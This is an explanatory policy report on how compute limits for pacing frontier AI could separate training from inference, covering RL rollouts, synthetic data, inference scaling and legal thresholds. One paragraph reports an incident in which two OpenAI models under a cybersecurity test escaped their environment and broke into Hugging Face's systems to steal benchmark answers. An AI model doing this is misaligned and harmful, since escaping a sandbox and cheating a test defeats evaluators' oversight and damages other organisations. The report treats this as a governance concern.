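# Separating training from inference in limits on AI compute

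## What training and inference are, and why a limit would treat them differently

Companies that build artificial intelligence use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Inference is the computation that runs a model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply, a block of code or a translated page. Some proposals to slow the most capable AI would limit compute for training while leaving companies free to build data centres that serve existing models to customers. Such a limit must separate training from inference, which is hard because the same chips do both and a growing part of training consists of running models. Legislators, officials and researchers have tried to draw the line at the training run, the chip, the monitored cluster, the data centre, the company's compute budget and the finished model.

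### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Policy researchers were interested in compute well before 2026. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that hardware is the easiest to govern of everything that goes into a model. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but advanced chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and large-scale AI work needs thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of power.

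On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon take over much of AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that growth. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and the letter does not mention chips, training runs or data centres. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording "slightly vague".

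In September one of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for an actual slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting model training. But a regulator cannot directly measure the rate of progress, so somebody must choose a quantity to stand in for it.

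Two months later, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to put it into operation. Leicht sorted the candidates into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further, and speed limits on progress itself. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), included speed limits among five principles for legislation. Under Anthropic's own first version of a speed limit, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to work on improving the next, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The division between training and inference matters most for limits on inputs, because anyone who caps compute has to say which compute the cap covers.

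### Chips and operations

Researchers measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are very large, so they are written as powers of ten, where 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. It can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. Newer chips are faster, and other firms' chips have different strengths, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. In January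 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Chips never reach their peak speed in real work, because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some fail in the middle of a job. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large training run.

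### What it costs to train a model and to run one

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces roughly the length of a short word.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model tries to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text and other data, and a program adjusts the model's parameters after every batch to make the predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. During inference, the model generates an answer to a prompt one token at a time, and its parameters stay fixed.

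Two rules of thumb give the cost of pretraining and of inference:

- Pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and T is the number of tokens the model generates. The 2 in the lower formula comes from one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training needs the same forward calculation and then a backward one, which determines how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, so the factor for training is 6.

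The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures needed to work through an example. This Chinese model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so N is 37 billion. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token that the finished model generates takes about 2 × 37 billion, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP.

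Training, then, uses three times as much compute per token as inference. Over a model's life, though, inference can easily use more compute in total. Once DeepSeek-V3 has generated about 44 trillion tokens, three times the size of its training data, running it has used as much compute as pretraining it did, and a popular service can keep going long after that. Sastry and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of development, but they treat deployment, in which a company may run many copies of the same model at once, as a separate stage. Their statement therefore doesn't imply that training uses more compute than serving customers does.

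Both formulas are approximations that leave out the extra computation very long texts require. The pretraining formula also covers only one successful run and excludes the experiments before it and the reinforcement learning after it.

### One cluster, two jobs

A cluster is a group of chips that engineers can run as a single system. Suppose that a company owns one of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and keeps it at 40% utilisation. It performs

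100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Lawmakers have used a training run of 10^26 FLOP to mark out the largest models. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performing 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second would finish such a run in 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the same speed, it would complete the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in 23 hours. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would shorten the 10^26 FLOP run to about two weeks. The cluster is less than 1% of the stock of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026.

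Now suppose the company uses the same machines to serve customers. With a model of DeepSeek-V3's size and the same 40% utilization, each chip can process about 5,400 tokens a second (4 × 10^14 operations per second ÷ 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token). The whole cluster can process about 540 million.

That figure is too high. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which the model ran on 12 machines of 8 H100s each and produced 22,300 output tokens a second per machine, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. That is about 2,800 tokens a second per chip, half the estimate. The chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for every new token, so generation is limited more by memory than by arithmetic, and the chip spends more of its time waiting. At the measured rate, the 100,000 chips would produce around 280 million tokens a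 second, or somewhat fewer once the company sets aside machines to read the prompts. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, that is enough for more than five million simultaneous conversations. With a model of 200 billion active parameters, the same chips could serve less than a fifth as many.

In the 29 days the cluster takes to do 10^26 FLOP of training, it could instead generate roughly 700 trillion tokens for customers. The company chooses between these two uses every time it schedules its machines.

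### Capacity and use

The example involves both capacity and use. The 100,000 chips are capacity, a stock that exists whether or not anyone switches the chips on. Training for 29 days or serving five million conversations is use. Epoch AI tracks the two separately, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes estimates of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference from what the same companies own. Use and ownership can differ because a company can rent chips it does not own, or own chips that other firms use.

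The same chips can switch between inference and training within a day. DeepSeek described its routine early in 2025, in a text that the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud reprints in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. During the day, every machine in the system served users. At night, when demand fell, the company moved some of them to research and training. An inspector who counted the chips at noon and again at midnight would have found the same number, even though part of the cluster had switched from inference to training.

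A site's floor space, power supply, cooling and chips limit how many operations it can perform per second, but the job it is running determines whether those operations train a model or answer customers' requests. Hardware can favour one job over the other. A large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while serving a model needs far fewer of those links, so a site with poor networking is a poor place to train. But a site that is good for training is usually good for inference too, and an owner who wants to keep both options will pay for the better network.

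Proposals that depend on the type of work therefore classify each job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of every workload its chips run. Each entry would record how many GPU-hours the workload took (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour), what kind of chip it ran on, which model was involved, and whether the work was research and development, inference for outside customers, inference inside the company, or monitoring. The type of work is harder to verify than the GPU-hours because it depends on the work's purpose, whereas GPU-hours leave physical traces such as electricity use. The same model producing the same kind of text may be answering a paying customer or writing training data for its successor.

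The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists both the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. The brief lists the two as though they were about equally hard to verify, but DeepSeek's night shift suggests that the allocation is harder, because one careful visit can establish the amount, while checking the allocation requires continuous records that somebody outside the company has reason to believe.

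### Why anyone would exempt inference

Given that trouble, the exemption for inference needs a good reason, and the first one its supporters give is financial. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and proposes AI policy, considers what companies should do with the compute freed up if a government makes them use less for developing models. Its two main answers are to do safety research and to earn revenue, most clearly by serving existing models. With that revenue, a company that has borrowed to build data centres can keep paying for them, and it has less reason to fight or evade the rule.

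Patients, programmers and schools benefit from a model when somebody runs it, so a halt to training takes away nothing they already have. New capabilities come from training, so people who worry about what the next model may be able to do, and whether anyone will control it, want to slow training.

US policymakers also have a strategic argument for limiting training but not inference. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and says this advantage allows faster AI research and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military. A limit on training alone would give up some of the research advantage but keep the additional AI workers.

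Parrack's account of research also shows a weakness in exempting all inference. More compute speeds up research partly because it lets a company run more AI models as researchers, and running those models is inference, so the exemption would cover it too. The AI Futures Project therefore exempts only external inference, which means running models for paying customers and other outside users. Inference for the company's own research counts against the limit.

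The group notes that, at the extreme, a government could require companies to spend 100% of their compute on external inference. This would amount to a pause on new frontier capabilities, and any chips that customers did not need would sit idle. Even this rule would not stop all progress, because companies might generate training data in advance and store it until the pause ended, and their human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group still concludes that companies could not do frontier training, which seems right if the inference really is external.

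A harder objection to exempting inference is that models can be dangerous while they are running. Nolan reports on an incident that alarmed many people in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing two of its models on a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers. A limit on training might have delayed such models, but it would not have restricted running them once they existed. Exempting inference makes sense if the main danger comes from future models, but much less sense if current ones are already too dangerous to run at scale.

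### The simpler rule: limit all compute

A government could avoid having to separate training from inference by capping total compute. It would count chips, or the power they use, regardless of what they were used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of pacing AI short of "shutting off the GPUs" requires knowledge of what companies use their compute for. A cap on total compute has the advantage of not requiring that knowledge. Such a cap is possible in principle because research, training and inference all depend on one supply chain, a dependence that *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI.

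A cap on total chips low enough to prevent a large training run would also sharply reduce inference. Suppose a government wants to make a 10^26 FLOP training run impossible for any one company within a year, and can limit only the number of chips each company has. At 40% utilisation, a single H100-equivalent performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the cap would have to be just below 8,000 chips. The company in the earlier example would lose 92% of its cluster, and its inference capacity would fall from 280 million tokens a second to about 22 million. With an exemption for inference, it could keep all 100,000 chips, if the government could be sure what they were being used for.

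A more generous cap might restrict training too little. If the government froze the company at 100,000 chips, customers would lose nothing at first, but the company could still fit 29 days of training into the year. A total cap sets only an upper bound on training, so the company would still decide how to divide its chips between training and customers. Under pressure from rivals, it might well take chips away from customers to keep its research going.

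Whoever enforced a total cap would also hold a lot of power, because the same office would ration AI use by hospitals and newspapers as well as by the laboratories. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing.

A limit that leaves inference unrestricted could ban training or allow some of it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two ways to verify such limits. Inspectors could check that the machines they monitor do nothing except run approved models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Or they could check the training itself, for instance that no run exceeds an agreed number of FLOP. Lui thinks checking training is arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue. Amodei's version of pacing,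 which keeps training going at a slower rate, would need a check of this kind.

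## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning mix training with inference

To check that no training run exceeds an agreed number of FLOP, an inspector has to know which operations belong to the run. This is fairly simple in pretraining, because the text exists before the run starts and nearly all the computation goes into adjusting the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates much of its training data during the run, and generating it is inference. Companies also use finished models to produce training data for new ones and to help with research, and they can get better answers from an existing model by letting it reason for longer.

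### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run small enough to follow in detail. Their company, Prime Intellect, took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on maths and programming problems. Each cycle had five steps:

1. A program draws 256 problems from a collection. This takes almost no computation.
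2. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt is called a rollout, so a cycle has 4,096 of them. This step is inference.
3. Another program scores the rollouts, either by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, less a deduction if the answer misses a requested length. No model runs in this step, but some companies use a second model as the judge, and then scoring is inference too.
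4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, in eight updates of 512 rollouts each. This is training in the narrow sense.
5. The training machines send the new weights, 62 gigabytes of them, to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next cycle begins.

The updates work by comparing attempts at the same problem. In GRPO, a widely used method, the program turns each score into an "advantage":

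advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them even though generating them has already used compute. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore kept generating until they had a full batch of rollouts the model could learn from.

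Rollouts often come from the same software that serves customers, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for making rollouts more efficient. The survey also lists some differences. In RL, the company decides when tasks arrive and cares more about when the whole batch finishes than how fast each reply comes. It repeats the same tasks in later cycles and replaces the model's weights as training goes on. It also has to make sure that the probabilities the model gave to its tokens match the ones the training program calculates. Someone with access to the company's records could use these differences to recognise a rollout, but the chips and the basic calculation are the same as in ordinary service.

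### How much of the work is inference

Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so if the program trained once on every token the model wrote, generation would be only a quarter of the work. Discarded rollouts change the balance. If k is the share of generated tokens that the program trains on, then

inference compute ÷ training compute ≈ 1 ÷ (3 × k)

and inference takes the larger part as soon as the program throws away more than two thirds of what the model writes. The formula counts operations. Chip time leans further towards inference, because of the waits for memory during generation.

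Published figures from 2025 and 2026 don't all measure the same thing. *History Rhymes* (2025), *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and Gholipour and colleagues give the share of running time that goes into rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues compared operations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *SCALECUA* (2026) give the number of GPUs that did each job. The last two describe agents that operate a computer through its screen.

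| Source | What the figure counts | Share for generating rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Time, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% (maths), 84% (code) |
| *History Rhymes* | Time, limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | Time, agent tasks | Over 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Time, shorter and longer answers | 49% and 58% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | Operations | About 82% |
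| *Beam Model Technical Report* | GPUs at full capacity | 82% |
| *Qwen-CUA* | GPUs | 50% |
| *SCALECUA* | GPUs | 25% |

The timings overstate generation's share of the computation, because in the systems measured the update can't start until the slowest rollout finishes, which leaves other chips idle. In the test by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase. The share also depends heavily on the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues found a much smaller share than the others because their model gave fairly short answers.

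Jaghouar and colleagues' figure corresponds to about 4.5 operations of inference for each operation of training. By the formula, the program would have trained on only 7% of the tokens. Filtering may explain part of this low share, or the team may have counted the operations the chips could have done at full speed. The team expects the ratio of inference to training to rise, because a model succeeds less often on harder problems, so more of its rollouts are useless for training.

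Beam is by far the largest of these runs. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and it activates 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Its RL lasted four weeks on up to about 10,500 GPUs, of which 8,576 did inference and 1,920 did the updates. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Four weeks on 8,576 inference GPUs would be about 240,000 GPU-days. The run did not always use that many GPUs, but generating rollouts probably still took more chip time than pretraining.

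The two agents that operate computers show that 80% is not a constant. In *SCALECUA*, the training program cuts each long session into segments. A setting that produces more and shorter segments makes the updates take more work, so the team moved GPUs from rollouts to updates. A regulator who could see only the updates could not reliably work out how much inference had gone into them, since the ratio of inference to updates in these examples runs from one third to more than four.

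### Rollouts away from the training cluster

Like other inference, rollouts need few fast links between chips, so a company can spread them over many places. Jaghouar and colleagues had volunteers around the world generate rollouts on their own hardware, and sent them new weights over the internet in about 14 minutes. The rollouts came from a version of the model at least two steps old. In smaller trials, they found that delays of up to four steps did no harm.

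Chips that serve customers can also generate rollouts for training. Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, point out that companies buy enough chips for peak demand. When they replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight GPUs, the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Their system, ROSE, keeps both the model customers use and the model in training on each chip, and uses spare capacity to generate rollouts. Customer requests have priority, and in tests with up to 64 serving GPUs, replies to customers stayed within the response-time targets.

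The serving chips can be in another data centre. An RL update leaves more than 95% of the weights unchanged, so ROSE sends only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. Training with ROSE ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips. DeepSeek reassigned whole machines at night, but under ROSE a single chip does serving and training work at the same time, so a record that lists one purpose per chip would be wrong.

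Rollouts leave one trace that ordinary service does not, the constant replacement of weights. Half of Beam's rollouts took longer than about 12 minutes, and 2% took more than an hour. Reflection's engineers sent new weights to the inference machines after every update without waiting for rollouts to finish, so a rollout could begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. If inspectors could confirm that a machine ran only an approved, unchanging model, as in the stricter of the two checks that Lui describes, the machine would be of little use for this kind of RL, though it could still generate training data.

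### Models that write training data for other models

Reflection trained Beam using both synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, and distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output. Before RL began, an earlier version of the model solved a sample of the tasks, and the team trained the new version on the good solutions. Later, the team used distillation to combine the abilities of two specialist models, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for conversation and safety, in a single model. The combined model attempted tasks, a specialist calculated how likely each possible next token was at every point, and the training program moved the combined model's probabilities towards the specialist's. The first two steps are inference, and only the third is training in the narrow sense.

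A large cluster can generate training data quickly. In about 15 hours, 100,000 H100s running DeepSeek-V3 could generate as much text as was used to pretrain the model. Good data takes longer because the model has to reason at length and the company discards failed attempts. Unless a rule forbids it, a company can also train on its model's conversations with customers.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference has quite different consequences for governance depending on where a company uses it. The company can use more inference to answer each customer request, or it can use more within a training programme, where the better answers become data for the next model.

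Extra inference in training works best where a program can check the result. A reasoning model can write many proofs or pieces of software, and the company keeps those that pass. For essays and other work without a clear right answer, the model can draft, revise and grade, though the grades are less reliable. It can also sort human writing and remove the poor documents. Ord thinks this use of inference would mainly allow pretraining to grow again after a shortage of good text held it back.

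Repeating the process could have larger effects. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It began with a neural network that knew nothing about the game, and each round of training went through the same sequence:

1. A search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it a much stronger player than the network alone.
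2. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way.
3. The network learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it could find them without the search.

The improved network then guided a better search in the next round. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best humans are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, a professional's level, because the inference used for search in the early rounds had improved the network itself.

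Whether language models can improve in the same way is uncertain. Ord lists several ways the process could stall, such as each round needing a larger model or the gains running out early, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made it work. Every game of Go also ends with a clear winner, but most of what people want from a language model has no such clear test of success. Beam's use of solutions from an earlier version is one round of this process, which is weaker evidence than many rounds that each brought a gain.

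Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of the loop in public data and found only conditions that would favour it. Companies use fewer parameters and more training text than would make the best use of training compute alone, which makes the models cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has also fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. That figure is uncertain, since another way of averaging the same data gives 32,000, or 27 without one extreme case. Both trends make synthetic data cheaper, but companies have good reason to want cheap inference for their customers anyway.

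If the loop did work, outsiders might not notice. Ord points out that inference during training counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act, but the Act requires oversight of models above its threshold only once a company places them on the European market. A company could make its best model much more capable and keep it in-house without that oversight.

### Agents that help with the research

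Rollouts and synthetic data end up in a training run, where an auditor might trace them, but the work of an AI agent that does research may leave nothing in the training data. An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. For Beam, agents took changes that programmers had made to public software and turned them into exercises. They worked out how to install the software, wrote tests for a correct solution, ran them and repaired what failed. The exercises were used in RL, but the agents' own work was internal inference, like the work of an employee who writes code.

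Other agents could go further, for example by testing a new training method or rewriting slow software. If one of them finds a way to reach the same result with half the computation, the next run can get twice as much from the same FLOP, and a cap on the size of the run does not account for that gain. Running the agents takes few chips. A thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens a second without a break, produce 50,000 tokens a second, which takes about 18 H100s with a model like DeepSeek-V3 at the speed LMSYS measured. A larger model and the long documents that agents have to read might raise the number a hundredfold, to about 1,800, which is still less than 2% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

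The experiments that the agents propose need a lot of compute, so a limit on training or research would cover them. Such a limit is probably the best way for a regulator to control automated research, but it depends on classifying experiments correctly. The agents' own inference also remains easy to hide among the traffic of a company that serves millions of people.

### The price of replacing training with inference

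In Ord's other case, the company uses its extra inference to answer requests, without changing the model's weights. Reasoning models do this by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Training and use are also connected here, because RL teaches the model to reason at length, and each answer then takes more compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord counts growth in RL compute separately from growth in compute per answer.

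Limits on training compute rest on the assumption that less training makes a model less capable. Ord gives an example of how this could fail, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like one trained with 10^27. This thousandfold difference in training follows roughly from earlier estimates that ten times more inference improves a model as much as three to ten times more pretraining. By those estimates, 10,000 times more inference would match about 80 to 10,000 times more pretraining.

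Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made those estimates at Epoch AI in 2023. They compared techniques such as writing out intermediate steps or generating many answers and choosing among them. By their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes, each technique can reduce training compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for 10 to 100 times more inference. The savings from techniques that work in the same way don't add up, so they expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. The exception was tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program that has to pass a test. A model can keep trying on these tasks, and a million times more inference could replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute.

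The price of inference matters most to a company with many customers. It pays for training once and spreads that cost over every use, but it pays for inference each time. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research therefore expects AI to become too expensive to be useful once inference per task passes some point. If each conversation needed 14 times as many tokens, the cluster that could hold five million conversations could hold fewer than 400,000. A company or government with one important question would hardly notice the same increase. Redwood Research also warns that models use more tokens partly because people give them larger tasks, so a rise in inference per task does not by itself mean that inference is replacing training.

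Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off on newer models by combining public test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For four tests, the study grouped results by the number of tokens used and the model's training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Using more tokens helped, but by less and less, and in most periods the runs that used the most tokens did not get the best scores. Models with more training compute did better at every token budget.

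The study's main figure for the exchange rate comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To reach a score of 70%, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two numbers differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

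Even 14 is probably too high as a multiple of compute, because it counts tokens and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. When a company gets the most out of its training budget, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has about a third of the parameters, so it needs about 4.5 times as many FLOP at inference. If the two groups of models were the same size and differed only in how much text they were trained on, the multiple would stay at 14. Either way, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute seems to take less inference compute on this test than the study's own number suggests, though the training figures for many commercial models are themselves estimates.

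Averages over different companies' models can mislead, so it helps to compare two models from the same family. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. They activate 3.6 and 5.1 billion parameters per token, so they use fairly similar amounts of compute per token. The larger model scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests how well an agent uses tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model has the advantage in these gains on harder tests. Each gain was measured between only two settings, low and high effort, so the factor of five is rough. If the pattern holds, inference compute is a poor substitute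 for training compute on the difficult tasks that worry regulators most.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives some support to this. Its researchers see reason to think new models usually reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any expense. However, Ruiloba Portilla's data do not cover repeated attempts whose results are checked, the case where Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings. Some of the flattening may also come from the tests, since no model can score more than 100%.

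### Models that go beyond their training budget per task

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, gives a reason to expect the plateaus to move. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any task during RL. In use, it may stop improving after 100,000 tokens, or it may still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the continued improvement "compute extrapolation". He thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 stopped improving beyond their training lengths, and that companies learned only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields, to train models that keep improving.

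The definition has to allow for a few unusually long tasks during training. Tillman therefore takes N to be the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all the training compute went to tasks using N or less. Two numbers then describe what happens above N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20 × N and no further has a ceiling of 20.
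- The slope compares the gain above N with the gain that the earlier trend would have given. If the trend would have taken a score from 60 to 80 and the model reaches 70, the slope is 0.5.

Tillman believes many models will have no definite ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million. High ceilings should be easiest to reach in mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Outsiders can't currently check any of this because only the company knows how much compute each task used in training.

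Tillman and Ruiloba Portilla may both be right. The study averages over several years of models, most of which predate the ability Tillman describes, and it uses tests that don't reward weeks of work. It did find that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown from one half-year to the next, as one would expect if ceilings were rising. It found no consistent change in how much each additional token raises scores.

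The effect of a limit on training depends on the ceiling. If companies had to stop training tomorrow, models with a low ceiling would stay about as capable as they are now. Models with a ceiling of a thousand would keep improving on hard problems as their owners bought more chips, and evaluators who had tested them on a modest budget would have underestimated them.

The price of inference will also change. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast that today's expense may not last long. Part of that fall comes from better new models, so a halt to training would slow it. Better chips and serving software would still lower costs, so the same budget would buy more reasoning from existing models.

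### Inference as an input and inference as a substitute

At least in principle, a regulator could account for inference used as an input to training by adding the compute that produced the rollouts, judgements and synthetic data to the compute of the run that used them. For Beam's RL at full size, that would mean counting about 10,500 GPUs instead of 1,920. The company would have to record where each output went. This method works badly for research agents, because nobody can say how many FLOP went into an idea. That is a reason to count all internal inference, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

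Adding up compute doesn't address the use of inference as a substitute for training, because that use produces no new model. A model that complied with the limit can do more on any task for which someone will pay for the extra inference. Distinguishing external from internal inference doesn't help either, because a customer who buys 10,000 times the usual amount of reasoning gets the same improvement as the company's own staff. A regulator could set the training limit lower to leave a margin. If inference can make up for a factor of ten in training compute, then keeping models below what 10^26 FLOP of training gives in normal use would require a limit of 10^25. But the right margin depends on the task and on the ceiling, and a lower limit would affect many more developers. The other option is to restrict how much compute anyone may spend on a single task, which would mean limiting inference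 as well as training.

A company can also use inference compute to produce training data. It can run its model with much more compute than usual to get answers the model could not normally give, store them, and later train a new model to give them with less compute. Until that training starts, this inference is hard to distinguish from that of a customer paying for a lot of compute to solve a difficult problem.

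## Legal thresholds: which computation counts as training

Lawmakers have already had to settle some of these borderline cases, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, as did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. To apply any of these thresholds, a company has to know which computation to include in its training total.

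### Duties above the line

A company may carry on training after it passes any of these thresholds, but it takes on duties that smaller developers don't have. In the EU it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, according to the entry *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law.

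Governments can still act against a particular model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a company to take a model off the EU market. The United States has no federal threshold, but ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of one group of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. California may go further. In November 2026 its Governor announced recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would be an actual limit, but on a use of AI rather than on the number of FLOP.

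A rough count of compute is enough when a threshold only triggers duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using compute thresholds as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A company that counts too much computation under such a threshold writes some unnecessary reports. If the threshold were a cap, the same mistake could make a training run illegal, so companies would have a much stronger reason to dispute what counts.

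### From a single number to a list of activities

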